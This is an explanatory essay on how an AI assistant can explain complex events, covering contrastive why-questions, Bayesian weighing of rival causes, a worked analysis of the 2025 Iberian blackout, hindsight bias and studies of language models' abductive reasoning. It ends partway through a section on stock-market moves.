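# How an AI assistant should explain why a complex event happened

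## What a why-question asks

People ask AI assistants why share prices fell this afternoon, why a government collapsed, or why a war began. An AI assistant is a conversational program that runs on a large language model, a system trained on a large body of text to generate its own replies. These events are often complex, meaning that many causes acted together and nobody can rerun the event without one of them to see what difference it made. Historians may still disagree about such an event a century later, but the assistant has to reply, usually within seconds, and many of the people asking will read no other explanation.

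How an AI assistant should explain an event depends first on what the person wants to know, which the wording of a why-question rarely makes clear. Philosophers and psychologists have worked on this problem for decades, and one example of a breakdown is enough to introduce the few terms they use.

### A car that will not start

A car will not start on a winter morning. This failure is the *target event*, the event someone wants to understand. A cause is anything that helped bring it about. The owner left the interior light on all night. This was the *trigger*, a cause close in time that set the event off. The battery was eight years old and held little charge. This was a *background condition*, a longer-standing circumstance that made the failure possible or more likely. "If the light had been off, the car would have started" is a *counterfactual*, a claim about what would have happened without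 some factor.

The owner is still guessing. A broken starter motor could also keep the car from starting, so the drained battery is only a *candidate cause*, a possible cause not yet checked against the evidence. Suppose a mechanic hears all this over the phone and puts the chance that it is the battery at 70%. *Calibration* is the match between stated confidence and how often the claims prove true. The mechanic is well calibrated if she is right about 70% of the time across all the cars she diagnoses with 70% confidence, so one car can't show whether she is.

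She can give three kinds of answer, and so can an AI assistant. She can give a *single account*, which is one causal story, such as that the light drained an old battery. She can give *rival explanations*, which are two or more competing stories, and say how well the evidence supports each. For example, the cause could be the battery or the starter motor, but the dim dashboard lamps point to the battery. Or she can express *explicit uncertainty* by saying, in words or numbers, how uncertain the cause is. For example, she might say she can't tell from a phone call. One reply can combine these.

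When a car won't start because a light was left on all night, most owners would call the light "the cause" and not mention the battery or the engine's need for current. John Stuart Mill thought people made this choice capriciously. The psychologists Cheng and Novick (1991) contrast his view with that of the legal philosophers Hart and Honoré, who held that the choice is sensible and systematic because people pick out the abnormal condition. Here that is the light, since engines always need current to start. But what seems abnormal depends on what people compare the case with.

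### The unspoken "rather than"

In *Making a Difference*, the philosopher Lipton uses an example from Hart and Honoré in which an Indian peasant attributes a famine in India to drought, while a World Health Organization official attributes it to the government's failure to stock enough food. The two can agree on the facts because, according to Lipton, they are answering different questions. The drought explains why India had a famine this year rather than in other years, and the lack of reserves explains why the famine happened in India rather than in another country. The alternative the asker has in mind is called the *contrast*, or foil.

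A well-known joke shows how an answer can address the wrong contrast. Somebody asks the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robs banks, and he says that that's where the money is. The asker wanted to know why he robbed banks rather than not robbing at all, but the reply explains why he robbed banks rather than other places. The reply is true and cites a real cause, but it doesn't help the asker. Sutton denied ever saying it. Mikkelson (2008), at the fact-checking site Snopes, quotes the autobiography in which he credits the line to a reporter who needed to fill out a story. In the same book, Sutton says he robbed banks because he enjoyed it and never felt more alive than when he was inside a bank, robbing it, which does address the contrast the asker intended.

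Van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatics of Explanation*, builds the contrast into the logical form of the question. "Why did Adam eat the apple?" can mean why Adam and not someone else, why the apple and not another fruit, or why he ate it and did not hand it back to Eve. "Because he was hungry" answers only the third question. In general, the question is "why P, in contrast to the other members of X?", where P is the event and X is a set of alternatives. A good answer must give information that favours P over the rest of X.

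When we ask why one thing happened rather than another, there is sometimes no answer. Van Fraassen's example is paresis, a disease that only some people with untreated syphilis develop. If a mother asks why her eldest son has paresis when his brothers do not, the answer is his untreated syphilis. But if everyone in his country club has untreated syphilis, there is no answer to why he alone among them has paresis. Van Fraassen also notes that physics explains a uranium atom's decay as the kind of thing uranium atoms do, but not why it decays at a particular moment. A cause can therefore be known relative to one contrast and unknown relative to another, so an assistant that reports a cause as unknown should say which contrast it cannot explain.

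Once the contrast is fixed, Lipton's own rule for finding the answer is to look for a cause of the event that has no counterpart in the history of the contrast. For example, the philosopher David Lewis went to Monash University rather than Oxford in 1979. An invitation from Monash explains this only if Oxford did not invite him. His wish to be among friends does not explain it, since he had good friends in both places. The rule follows Mill's method of difference, which, like a controlled experiment, compares a case where the effect occurs with a similar case where it does not.

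A specific contrast also makes the counterfactual easier to assess. If we imagine only that India had no famine, we can't tell whether that is because the rains came or because the granaries were full. Comparing India with other countries that suffered the same drought holds the drought fixed and leaves the granaries as the difference. Lipton concedes that two real cases seldom differ in only one respect, and he leaves open how to explain a contrast when several differences reinforce or counteract each other, as is normal in wars and markets.

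Hilton (1991), in *A conversational model of causal explanation*, brought the idea into psychology. For Hilton, every why-question has an implicit "rather than", and whatever the event and the contrast have in common becomes background. The answer to why the United States dropped the atomic bomb on Japan therefore depends on the contrast. If the contrast is defeating Japan by conventional means, the answer concerns the lives that would have been lost in a campaign across the Pacific islands. If the contrast is bombing North Korea in 1951, the answer is that in 1945 the United States had no nuclear retaliation to fear from Japan's allies. The war between the two countries was also necessary, but they were at war whether or not the bomb was dropped, so mentioning it explains nothing. Hilton adds that an explanation is a turn in a conversation and should be probably true, informative, relevant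 and clear; Sutton's supposed reply is true and clear but irrelevant.

### Why did war begin in 1914?

Suppose someone asks why the First World War began in 1914 rather than 1912. Europe had its alliances and its arms race in both years, so these alone can't explain the timing. Levy and Mulligan (2021), in *Why 1914 but Not Before?*, compare the crisis of July 1914 with those of 1905, 1908–9, 1911 and 1912–13, which arose under similar international and domestic conditions but did not end in a war between great powers. They argue that a fuller answer has to include the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne. In their view it was more than a pretext, because it removed the strongest advocate of peace in Vienna. Mulligan, in *First World War*, also asks why, if the international system was so militarised, the great powers had stayed at peace with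 one another for 44 years.

Another person may ask why a quarrel between Austria-Hungary and Serbia did not stay between them. The assassination is part of the history of both the local war and the general one, so it can't explain why one became the other. The answer has to concern what drew in Russia, Germany, France and Britain. The relevant days are also different. Otte (2014), in *Localizing the war*, concentrates on 26 to 28 July, after Austria-Hungary and Serbia had broken off diplomatic relations and so created a new situation in Europe.

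If the question is why there was war rather than peace, the answer should focus on the refusal to settle. The encyclopedia 1914-1918-online treats the murder as the trigger and says that some governments kept looking for a diplomatic solution, while Vienna and Berlin wanted neither another conference nor mediation. It also cautions against citing alliances as the reason, since before the war they had arguably done more to restrain conflict than to cause it. Historians contest much of this, but even if they agreed, no single answer would suit all three askers.

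### Guessing the contrast

Besch and Gerstenberg (2026), in *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, tested how listeners recover the contrast when people leave it unsaid. They showed 200 people 15 vignettes, which were three versions each of five short written scenes. In one, Frank would like cooler air, and Sally opens the window. A quarter of the participants saw the question "Why did Sally open the window?" and chose, from three options, what the asker had meant. The other three groups never saw a why-question. One judged what could happen next, before learning what Sally did. Another judged which alternative was closest to what she did, and the third judged what could have happened instead.

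Judgements of what could have happened instead best predicted the contrast people chose. Across the 45 options, the correlation was r = .82, where 1 is a perfect match, against .62 for closeness and .58 for what people expected beforehand. The window scene suggests why. Before anyone acts, Frank is the obvious person to do something about the heat. Once the reader knows that Sally opened the window, the natural alternative is that she turned on the air conditioning, which would have worked better. The experiment cannot cleanly isolate hindsight because the judgements overlap a good deal, with expectations before and after the event correlating at .86. Still, hindsight taken alone accounted for about two thirds of the variation in people's choices, twice the share of prior expectation.

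Besch and Gerstenberg then gave the same vignettes to four language models, 50 times each. Meta's Llama-3.1-70B favoured the most common human answer in 12 of the 15 vignettes, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did so in 10. Two much smaller models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, did so in 6 and 5, and random guessing among three options would match the human answer in about 5. The models' judgements of what could have happened instead also fitted their choices less well than people's judgements fitted theirs. These judgements accounted for 37% of the variation in GPT-5.2's choices and 31% in Llama's. On a stricter test using individual choices, none of the judgements predicted any model's choices better than treating the three options as equally likely.

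This is thin evidence about current assistants. All four models date from 2025 or earlier, and each had to reply with a single letter, without room to reason or any earlier conversation to draw on. The scenes also concern one person's action, not a war. But an open question about a war allows far more than three contrasts, and the human readers did not all agree with one another, so even a model that always found the most common reading would misread some askers. Besch and Gerstenberg suggest that people talking to chatbots may need to spell out the contrast, but the assistant can also spell it out in its answer.

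### Before explaining anything

An assistant should first check whether the event happened as the question describes it. Van Fraassen, following the philosopher Sylvain Bromberger, notes that "Why P?" is in order only if P is true. If P is false, the assistant should say so. If someone asks why the stock market crashed today when the main index fell by half a percent, the assistant should give that figure before discussing any cause. It has to look up recent events because they happened after the model's training. Lipton observes that "Why E rather than F?" also presupposes that F did not happen. For example, "Why did our shares fall when everyone else's rose?" has a false premise if everyone else's fell too. After correcting a false premise, the assistant can answer the closest question whose premise is true.

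Some why-questions contain an accusation. Someone who asks "Why did the central bank wreck the economy?" assumes that the economy was wrecked, that the central bank caused it, and that the bank is to blame. Van Fraassen borrows an example of a fatal road accident from the philosopher N. R. Hanson to show that one death can have many causes. A physician would give the cause as multiple haemorrhage, a barrister as the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder as a defective brake block, and a town planner as the tall shrubbery at the turning. These answers can all be true. The planner takes the brakes as given and asks what a clearer view would have changed, while the carriage-builder takes the shrubbery as given and asks what better brakes would have changed. Only the barrister finds fault, and evidence about brakes and shrubbery isn't enough for that, because he also needs a standard of care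 that the driver failed to meet.

It is easy to confuse what caused an event with who is to blame for it, partly because breaking a rule is abnormal and people tend to pick abnormal conditions as causes. Hilton, for example, describes the lives saved by the atomic bomb as the explanation that justified the decision to use it. A belief that the bomb would save lives could have caused that decision. Whether it did save lives is a separate question about its results, and whether the belief excused the act is a moral question. An assistant should give the causal answer first, explaining who did what and what followed. If the user wants to know who is to blame, the assistant can then name the standard it is applying and mention who rejects that standard.

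The assistant can assume a contrast when the conversation has already fixed it, as when a user who has been reading about the crisis of 1912 asks "so why 1914?". When one reading of the question is likelier but another would change the answer, the assistant should state the contrast it has chosen. A phrase such as "compared with the earlier crises, which ended without a general war" is quick to read and lets the user object if they meant a different one. It makes sense to ask the user when the readings lead to quite different answers, none is likelier than the others, and covering them all would overwhelm the reader.

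Asking clarifying questions has a drawback that is easy to miss. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people used an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing earbuds or an apartment. The assistant asked half of them two clarifying questions before answering. Each participant saw three answers, two of which broke a requirement written in the brief. For instance, one answer respected the user's wish to install a smart lock himself, but the lock would arrive after the deadline.

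The people who had answered questions felt better understood (5.4 against 4.9 on a seven-point scale) and were more satisfied, and fewer of them asked for a new answer better suited to their preferences. They also spent less time reading the answer, 55 seconds on average against 81, and felt less need to double-check it. They accepted 52% of the faulty answers unchanged, compared with 39% in the other group. For correct answers, the figures were 76% and 61%, so the questions raised acceptance about as much for faulty answers as for correct ones. People most often left faults uncorrected in the parts of the decision that the assistant had asked about.

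Zheng and colleagues' earbuds task differs from explaining a war, and a careful reader could catch its planted faults by comparing the answer with the brief. A false causal claim is harder to catch. The worry still applies, because a user who tells the assistant which contrast she means may feel understood, but she has given it no evidence about the cause. Stating the assumed contrast therefore seems a better default than asking about it, since the user can correct a misreading without an exchange that makes the answer feel already checked. This is a judgement, because Zheng and colleagues did not test stated assumptions.

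## Finding and weighing possible causes

Once an assistant knows which contrast to explain, it has to reason backwards from the event to its cause. Philosophers call this *abductive reasoning*, or inferring the explanation that best accounts for what someone observed. Charles Sanders Peirce, the philosopher who gave it its logical form, said roughly that if we observe a surprising fact, and that fact would be expected if A were true, we have reason to suspect A. This is only a suspicion, because another cause might also explain the fact. *Wiring the 'Why'* (Salimi, Parnian and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into two stages, producing candidate explanations and then selecting the best.

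### From suspicion to judgement

The mechanic on the telephone can go through both stages in a minute or two. She lists the candidate causes: a drained battery, a broken starter motor, an empty tank, and "something else", because the true cause may be one she hasn't thought of. For each one, she works out what she would expect to find if it were true. A drained battery should leave the lamps dim, a broken starter motor should leave them bright, and an empty tank should let the engine turn over without starting. She then asks about the lamps, because the answer distinguishes a drained battery from a broken starter motor. Asking about the car's colour would not help, because no colour is more likely under one candidate than another.

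When she hears the answer, she raises or lowers her confidence in each explanation. Finally, she asks whether this car would have started with a charged battery. If the starter motor is also broken, it would not have, and she would be wrong to blame the battery alone.

An assistant should list the possible causes before judging its favourite explanation, because how strongly evidence supports one explanation depends on what the alternatives are. Fairfield and Charman (2017) show why in *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing*. Process tracing is political scientists' term for working out why a single event happened from detailed evidence about it. Suppose the police find suspect A's glove at the scene of a murder. The glove counts heavily against A if the only other suspect is a total stranger to A, but it proves little if the only other suspect is A's bitter ex-spouse, who could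 have planted it.

The explanation "something else" has the same problem, since nobody can say what to expect if it is true. It still belongs on the list, and its probability should rise when every named explanation fits the evidence badly.

Each candidate also needs a starting probability, or *prior*. This can come from a base rate, such as how often share prices move this much on a day without news. Fairfield and Charman suggest giving every candidate an equal prior when there is no reason to favour any of them, or trying several sets of priors to see whether the conclusion changes. They would also accept letting readers choose their own priors and reporting only how strongly the evidence favours one explanation over another.

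### Van Evera's four tests

Evidence varies in how strongly it can support an explanation or rule it out. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera distinguished four tests that evidence can provide. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) classifies them by whether an explanation must pass the test to survive and whether passing is enough to establish it.

A *hoop test* is one that an explanation must pass to remain possible. A drained battery must dim the lamps, so if they burn at full strength, the battery is ruled out. If they are dim, the battery remains a possible cause, but so does a corroded cable, which would dim them too. A *smoking gun* test confirms an explanation if it passes, but doesn't rule it out if it fails. If the mechanic opens the starter motor and finds its shaft snapped, she has found the cause, but an intact shaft doesn't rule out the motor, which can fail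 in other ways.

A *straw in the wind* test changes the judgement only slightly. For example, if the owner has left the light on before, the battery is a little more likely to be the cause. A *doubly decisive* test either confirms a cause or rules it out. The mechanic could swap batteries with a neighbour's identical car. The battery was at fault if the trouble moves to the neighbour's car, and fine if the trouble stays with the owner's.

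Collier warns against treating these categories rigidly, and Mahoney notes that hoop and smoking-gun tests become straw-in-the-wind tests when there is considerable doubt about them. The mechanic, for instance, has only the owner's word that the lamps look dim, and the owner is judging them in daylight.

### Updating by degrees

Fairfield and Charman go further and argue that the labels are unnecessary, because evidence always confirms by degrees. Their alternative is Bayes' rule, the theorem in probability that says how far to change a belief when evidence arrives. For two rival explanations, H1 and H2, and a piece of evidence E, it reads:

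P(H1 given E) / P(H2 given E) = [P(H1) / P(H2)] × [P(E given H1) / P(E given H2)]

The left side is the odds on H1 against H2 after seeing the evidence, and the first bracket is the odds beforehand. The second bracket is the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the evidence if H1 is true divided by its probability if H2 is true. If dim lamps are four times as probable with a drained battery as with a broken starter motor, seeing them multiplies the odds on the battery by four.

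Van Evera's tests then become different pairs of probabilities. The figures below are illustrative.

| Test | Chance of the evidence if the explanation is true | Chance if the rival is true | Finding it multiplies the odds by | Not finding it multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| Hoop | 99% | 50% | about 2 | 0.02 |
| Smoking gun | 20% | 0.4% | 50 | 0.8 |
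| Doubly decisive | 99% | 1% | 99 | 0.01 |

Estimating how likely the evidence is under each explanation can show that it is weaker than it seemed. Fairfield and Charman discuss a published example of "smoking gun" evidence that had a 20% chance of appearing under the favoured explanation and a 5% chance under the alternative, so it multiplies the odds by only four. They suggest reserving the word "decisive" for evidence that multiplies the odds by about a thousand. Weak clues can meet that standard together, since ten separate clues that each double the odds multiply them by 1,024.

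The clues have to be independent. If a newspaper reports a story in May and an official repeats it to a researcher in December, the official may have read it in the newspaper, so the two together are weaker evidence than two independent reports. Similarly, if an assistant searches the web and finds the same claim on ten news sites that all copied one agency, it should not count them as ten independent reports.

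Fairfield and Charman advise treating "this source said X" as the evidence, not X itself, and asking how likely the source would be to say it under each explanation. Suppose a president's adviser says that a pension reform passed because the president persuaded the public. The adviser would have good reason to say this if it were true, but might also say it to cover up bribes to members of congress, so the statement is weaker evidence for persuasion over bribery than it first seems.

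All these probabilities are judgements, and Fairfield and Charman admit that assigning them involves a good deal of arbitrariness. They see the arithmetic partly as a way to find where two people disagree. Bennett (2022), in *A Seminal Achievement*, thinks the logic helps even people who prefer to use it without explicit numbers. That approach seems right for an assistant in most conversations. It can consider how surprising each clue would be under each explanation without giving a ratio for every one.

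### Heuer's analysis of competing hypotheses

Intelligence agencies have a procedure for weighing possible causes, which Richards Heuer, who developed methods for American intelligence analysts, called the *analysis of competing hypotheses*. The analyst draws a grid with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side, then rates how consistent each item is with each hypothesis, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to +2 (highly consistent). The analyst removes items that fit every hypothesis equally well, adds up only the negative ratings, and ranks the hypothesis with the least evidence against it as the most likely.

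The grid makes the analyst compare every clue with every hypothesis, as Bayes' rule requires. The scoring is harder to defend because it ignores supporting evidence. Suppose four clues strongly favour one hypothesis and one strongly contradicts it, while four clues barely bear on another hypothesis and one mildly contradicts it. The first scores −2 and the second −1, so the second ranks higher. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) add that the method departs from Bayes' rule when some hypotheses start out much more likely than others.

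Fifty British intelligence analysts took part in a direct test of whether the method improves judgement. Half had just trained in it and had to use it, while the other half worked however they liked. They all read about a detainee from an invented region with four tribes, including how large each tribe was and how common twelve traits were in it, and then gave the probability that the detainee belonged to each tribe. The four probabilities should sum to 100%, but on average they summed to 177% among the analysts using the method and 154% among the others. The first group's probabilities differed from those calculated by Bayes' rule by an average of 26 percentage points, and the second group's by 21. With 25 people in each group, both differences between the groups could be due to chance, so the experiment gives no sign that the method helped but does not prove that it did harm.

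The method did help the analysts recognise which traits were informative. Their ratings of the traits' usefulness correlated .68 with a mathematical measure of usefulness, compared with .17 in the other group. But this didn't make their probabilities more accurate. Rescaling each analyst's four probabilities to sum to 100% helped more, cutting the average error by about a third.

There is also little evidence that the method does what it should to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as supporting what one already believes. *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Lehner et al., 2008) found this bias in a fairly realistic task, and the method reduced it only among people without experience as analysts. Whitesmith's 2019 work, described in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (2020), found no reduction. An assistant can reasonably borrow the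 grid, leave out Heuer's scoring, and check that the probabilities of mutually exclusive explanations total no more than 100%.

### The Iberian blackout

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, the electricity supply of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed. Explanations followed within hours. Reversemode's *Spain's blackout* (2025) records that the president of Andalusia, a Spanish region, thought a cyberattack was likely. Carbon Brief's *What we do – and do not – know about the blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2025) lists other explanations that were circulating by 30 April. News agencies cited a "rare atmospheric phenomenon". Many commentators blamed solar power, which was supplying 59% of Spain's electricity. Solar panels have no heavy spinning turbines, whose *inertia* slows sudden changes in the grid's frequency. Some analysts pointed instead to oscillations, swings in power and frequency that had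 crossed the European grid shortly before the blackout. The Spanish prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, said on the afternoon of the blackout that he had no conclusive information and ruled nothing out.

Suppose an assistant had to explain that evening why a disturbance became a total collapse rather than a local fault. It might start with 30% on low inertia, 20% on oscillations, 10% each on a cyberattack and the weather, and 30% on something else. All the probabilities in this example are illustrative.

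The odds of a cyberattack are the easiest to update. The Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica, said the next day that it had found no intrusion into its control systems. The Sun Malaysia's *Spain says no cyberattack on grid operator during blackout* reports that in mid-May the energy minister told parliament that an analysis of all the relevant data had found no sign of an attack on the operator. If hackers had brought down the grid, there might be a one in ten chance that investigators would find nothing after two weeks. If they had not, investigators would almost certainly find nothing. The likelihood ratio is about 1:10, so the odds of a cyberattack against low inertia fall from 1:3 to about 1:30. The two statements count as one clue because both probably drew on the operator's records. They also cover only the operator, not every power plant, which is another reason not to lower the odds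 further.

The Portuguese operator, REN, said that news agencies had wrongly attributed the weather explanation to it, which left that explanation without a source. Slides by EPRI (2025), an American electricity research institute, describe the day as sunny and dry, with high winds in the south. The slides also give evidence against low inertia as a cause. EPRI reports "plenty of inertia" before the event, because many conventional generators were running at their minimum output.

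None of the four explanations had led anyone to expect the evidence that emerged next. On 9 May, ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, published a timeline showing that power plants in southern Spain had disconnected from the grid over about 20 seconds while the voltage rose. By June, according to S&P Global's *Spain blackout probe to focus on reasons for overvoltage* (2025), investigators wanted to know why the first plants had disconnected. A shortage of inertia gives no particular reason to expect voltage to rise. Oscillations fit the evidence only partly, since Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* reports that there were no notable ones at 12:32, when the collapse began.

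So the list needs a new entry, a failure to control voltage, which had been an unnoticed part of "something else". Fairfield and Charman advise starting again with the longer list. The table below splits the original 30% into 10% for voltage and 20% for what remains unknown. Each factor is the probability of a clue under that explanation divided by its probability under "something else", so the factor for "something else" is always 1.

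| Explanation | Prior | No intrusion found | Fair weather, claim disowned | Ample inertia | Grid readings around 12:32 | Product | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure to control voltage | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 60 | 63% |
| Something else | 20 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 20 | 21% |
| Oscillations | 20 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 10 | 11% |
| Low inertia | 30 | 1 | 1 | 1/5 | 1/2 | 3 | 3% |
| Cyberattack | 10 | 1/10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1% |
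| Weather | 10 | 1 | 1/10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1% |

The products sum to 95, and dividing each by 95 gives the last column. The ranking at the bottom is fairly reliable, but the 63% depends heavily on the starting percentages. If voltage had started at 2% and "something else" at 28%, the same evidence would leave voltage at 22% and "something else" at 51%. The assistant should then say that the cause is probably still missing from the list.

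A statement should hardly change the odds if the speaker would have made it whether or not it was true. The head of Red Eléctrica's parent company said Red Eléctrica was not to blame. She would probably have said so either way, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. The Spanish government's inquiry, published in June, later blamed both bad planning by Red Eléctrica and errors at conventional power plants.

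The official technical investigation took until 20 March 2026. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), the work of 49 specialists, describes a chain reaction driven by voltage. Power plants help hold voltage down by absorbing *reactive power*, which moves back and forth through the grid without doing useful work. When the voltage rose too far, plants disconnected to protect their equipment. This stopped them from absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and more plants disconnected. Three large groups of generators dropped out within 20 seconds, and four seconds later Spain lost its alternating-current lines to France and Morocco.

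The grid was unable to stop this for several reasons. Some conventional generators did not control voltage as the rules required. Renewable plants ran at a fixed setting regardless of voltage. Operators had to manually switch on the equipment that lowers voltage, and only 58% of its capacity was connected at 12:32. Spain also allowed up to 435 kilovolts on its main lines, compared with 420 in Portugal, so there was little margin before plants began to disconnect.

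The sum therefore roughly matched the official account of what drove the collapse and of the role of low inertia. Engineers quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Final blackout report by European operators* (2026) say that a grid with more inertia would have collapsed anyway. But the sum gave oscillations only 11%, while ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) lists them among the factors that combined to cause the blackout. In the half hour before the collapse, operators had damped the oscillations by changing how power flowed through the grid, which raised the voltage. The oscillations had therefore contributed to the rise in voltage, but the sum treated the two as competing causes.

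Some plant owners told the panel that they kept no record of why their generators disconnected, and the exact role of the oscillations is still unclear.

### Contribution, main cause and share

"Oscillations, 11%" could mean the chance that oscillations contributed to the blackout at all, the chance that they were the main cause, or the fraction of the blackout that they account for. Answers about causes often switch between these meanings.

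The chances that various factors contributed do not have to sum to 100%, because several factors can contribute to the same event. After reading the panel's findings, someone might put the chance of a contribution at 95% for the conventional generators, 90% for the fixed settings of renewable plants, 85% for manual switching and 70% for oscillations. These illustrative figures sum to 340%. An assistant that scales them down to sum to 100% will make every one of them too low. Each figure is a counterfactual estimate. The 85%, for example, is the chance that the blackout would not have happened if the operators had been able to switch the equipment automatically.

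The candidates' chances of being the *main* cause must sum to 100% if the list includes "no single main cause". For the Iberian blackout, that entry would have matched the conclusion of ENTSO-E's panel, which found no single root cause. The engineer Bialek (2026), in *Iberian blackout*, names a direct cause, "overlooked interactions between power system oscillations and voltage stability". The two accounts are closer than they sound, since Bialek's cause is itself a combination.

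Collier warns, in a note added in 2019, that rival explanations are not always mutually exclusive. When two causes may have worked together, Fairfield and Charman suggest treating each mixture of them as a separate explanation. Their example is presidents who win elections by promising protectionism and then open up the economy. Such a president may believe that this serves the voters or may hope to profit from it. The possible explanations are then that the president acted mainly for the voters, for both reasons but mostly for the voters, for both about equally, for both but mostly for profit, or mainly for profit. These exclude one another, so their probabilities can sum to 100%. Fairfield and Charman note that someone still has to define "mostly".

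Giving each cause a share of an effect makes sense only when the causes' contributions add up. The three large groups of generators that disconnected in Spain had been producing 355, 727 and 928 megawatts. Together they removed 2,010 megawatts, of which their shares were 18%, 36% and 46%. Each group would have removed the same amount if the others had stayed connected. The blackout itself can't be divided this way if it required several causes together.

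The car example shows why. Suppose a new battery would have survived a night with the light on, and the old battery would have started the car if the light had been off. Both the light and the old battery were then necessary. Removing either one prevents the whole failure, so each seems to account for 100% of it. Adding the causes one at a time doesn't help, because neither produces the failure alone and whichever is added second gets all the credit.

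The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, averages over both orders and gives each cause 50%. That split is a convention, and it depends on how the causes are listed. If the light stayed on because the owner forgot it and because the car's warning buzzer was broken, listing those separately gives three necessary causes with a third each. The light's share of the blame then rises from half to two thirds, though nothing about the car has changed. When a user asks what percentage of a war or a crash was due to one cause, the assistant should say that the event needed several causes together, if the evidence suggests that, and then give the chance that it would have happened without the one in question.

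Counterfactuals mislead when each cause was enough by itself. If a car's battery is dead and its starter motor is broken, repairing only one won't start the car, so testing each fault separately would wrongly rule out both. Asking what would have happened with neither fault avoids this mistake.

### Hindsight

People who explain an event already know that it happened, and this distorts how they weigh the evidence. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). His participants read a short passage about a little-known episode, such as the 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He told some of them nothing about the outcome, and gave each of the others one of four possible outcomes as the true one. Participants then estimated how likely each of the four had been. For the war, these were a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate,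 and a stalemate followed by a peace settlement.

Fischhoff gave people the same passage to read but told only some of them how the conflict ended. Those who did not know the ending gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those told that the British had won gave it 57%. Telling people that the Gurkhas had won, which was false, also raised their estimate for that outcome. Knowing the outcome also changed which facts in the passage people thought mattered. When Fischhoff asked others to answer as if they did not know the outcome, they could not fully ignore it, and they overestimated how much people without that knowledge would have foreseen.

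This matters for causes because listing candidates partly means deciding which earlier facts were significant. After a blackout, two bouts of oscillation in the preceding half hour look like a warning. To judge whether they were, an investigator needs to know how often grids oscillate without collapsing. The table above has the same flaw, since anyone who now gives voltage a prior of 10% already knows the answer. A fairer prior would come from what engineers wrote before 28 April. Language models probably have the same problem, because nearly everything they read about the causes of a famous event was written by people who knew how it turned out.

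### How language models handle new evidence

*AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models on 27 datasets that require abductive reasoning, from medical diagnosis to detective stories. The models found it much harder to produce an explanation than to recognise one. On ART, a dataset of everyday situations, they picked the better of the supplied explanations 84.5% of the time on average, but only 38.2% of the explanations they wrote themselves were correct. A model that weighs causes well may still fail because the right one isn't among those it comes up with.

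In one dataset about cyberattacks, models received 15 to 25 pieces of evidence over four to six turns and named the group responsible after each turn. In 78.5% of 400 trials, the model named the same group every time. Models went from a wrong first answer to a right final one in only 7 trials, and from right to wrong in 2. Even the best model, Gemini-3.8-Flash, gave the right final answer only 44% of the time, so most of the answers that never changed were wrong.

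Salimi and colleagues conclude that models anchor on the explanation they form from the first evidence. That is plausible, but a model that had never learned about the right group could not have switched to it, even if it was open to new evidence. The smallest model, Qwen-3.5-2B, changed its answer in 48% of trials and was never right. The researchers also switched off the models' built-in reasoning, or minimized it where they could not switch it off, and ran each trial only once. The eight models did not include the strongest available in late 2026.

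More reasoning does not always make a model's answers more accurate. On the datasets that supplied all the evidence at once, the researchers also had the models write out their reasoning steps, called a *reasoning trace*, before answering. Accuracy was highest for short traces and fell as they grew longer. In two of the three models that the researchers examined for this, answers with long traces were less accurate than direct answers. This may be because harder problems produce longer traces, although the pattern also held within datasets and among inputs of similar length. Traces helped when the answer required chaining facts together. On one such dataset, they raised the score of a small model, Qwen-3.5-4B, from 13% to 68%. Traces often lowered scores when the task was to come up with a hypothesis.

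The content of a trace was a better sign of whether its answer was correct than its length was. Traces that ended in a correct answer used more of the evidence (72% of the observations, against 61% for incorrect ones) and compared the candidates more thoroughly. Incorrect traces more often contained a contradiction that the model didn't resolve, and this difference appeared from the first steps.

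An assistant can quickly check for anchoring by weighing the same clues again in reverse order, starting from the full list of candidates. Under Bayes' rule, the order in which evidence arrives should not change the final probabilities unless the order is itself informative. If a different explanation ranks first the second time, the assistant has therefore made a mistake in at least one of the two passes.

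## Explaining why markets moved

An assistant asked why the stock market fell today will usually give a reason, because a web search will find one in a news report. Whether it should repeat that reason depends partly on how often anyone can identify the cause of such a fall. Economists have studied this for large market moves going back more than a century, and the assistant can use their figures to set the starting probability for "something else" on its list of candidate causes.

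### How often newspapers can name a cause

In standard finance theory, share prices change when investors learn something new about companies' future profits or about the *discount rate*, the rate at which they mark down money that will arrive later. Large moves should therefore follow important news. In *What Moves Stock Prices?* (1988), Cutler, Poterba and Summers found it difficult to trace more than a third of the variance in the market's returns (how widely they spread around their average) to macroeconomic news. Their list of news might have been too short, so they also looked at major political and world events. The market reacted relatively little to these, and it often moved a lot on days when they could find no major news.

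The unexplained two thirds of the variance may still have had causes, such as investors acting on information missing from the data or on guesses about one another. Keynes, for example, argued that investors price shares by what they think other people think the shares are worth.

In *What Triggers Stock Market Jumps?* (2021, revised 2025), Baker, Bloom and colleagues started instead with large market moves and looked up what newspapers had blamed for them. Their sample has 8,049 daily "jumps" in 19 national markets. In the United States, a jump is a rise or fall of at least 2.5% in a day. The US data include 1,179 jumps from 1900 to the end of 2023, on 3.5% of trading days. In other countries the threshold ranges from 2% to 4% and is higher for more volatile markets.

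More than 45 people read newspaper articles published before the market next opened. Each reader had to pass a test on 50 articles that the researchers had already classified. Readers then sorted each journalist's explanation into one of 17 categories, such as corporate earnings or monetary policy, including one for when the journalist gave no explanation or called the cause unknown. If a journalist gave several reasons without saying which mattered most, the reader treated the first as the primary one.

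The share of moves without an explanation depends on their size and on the period:

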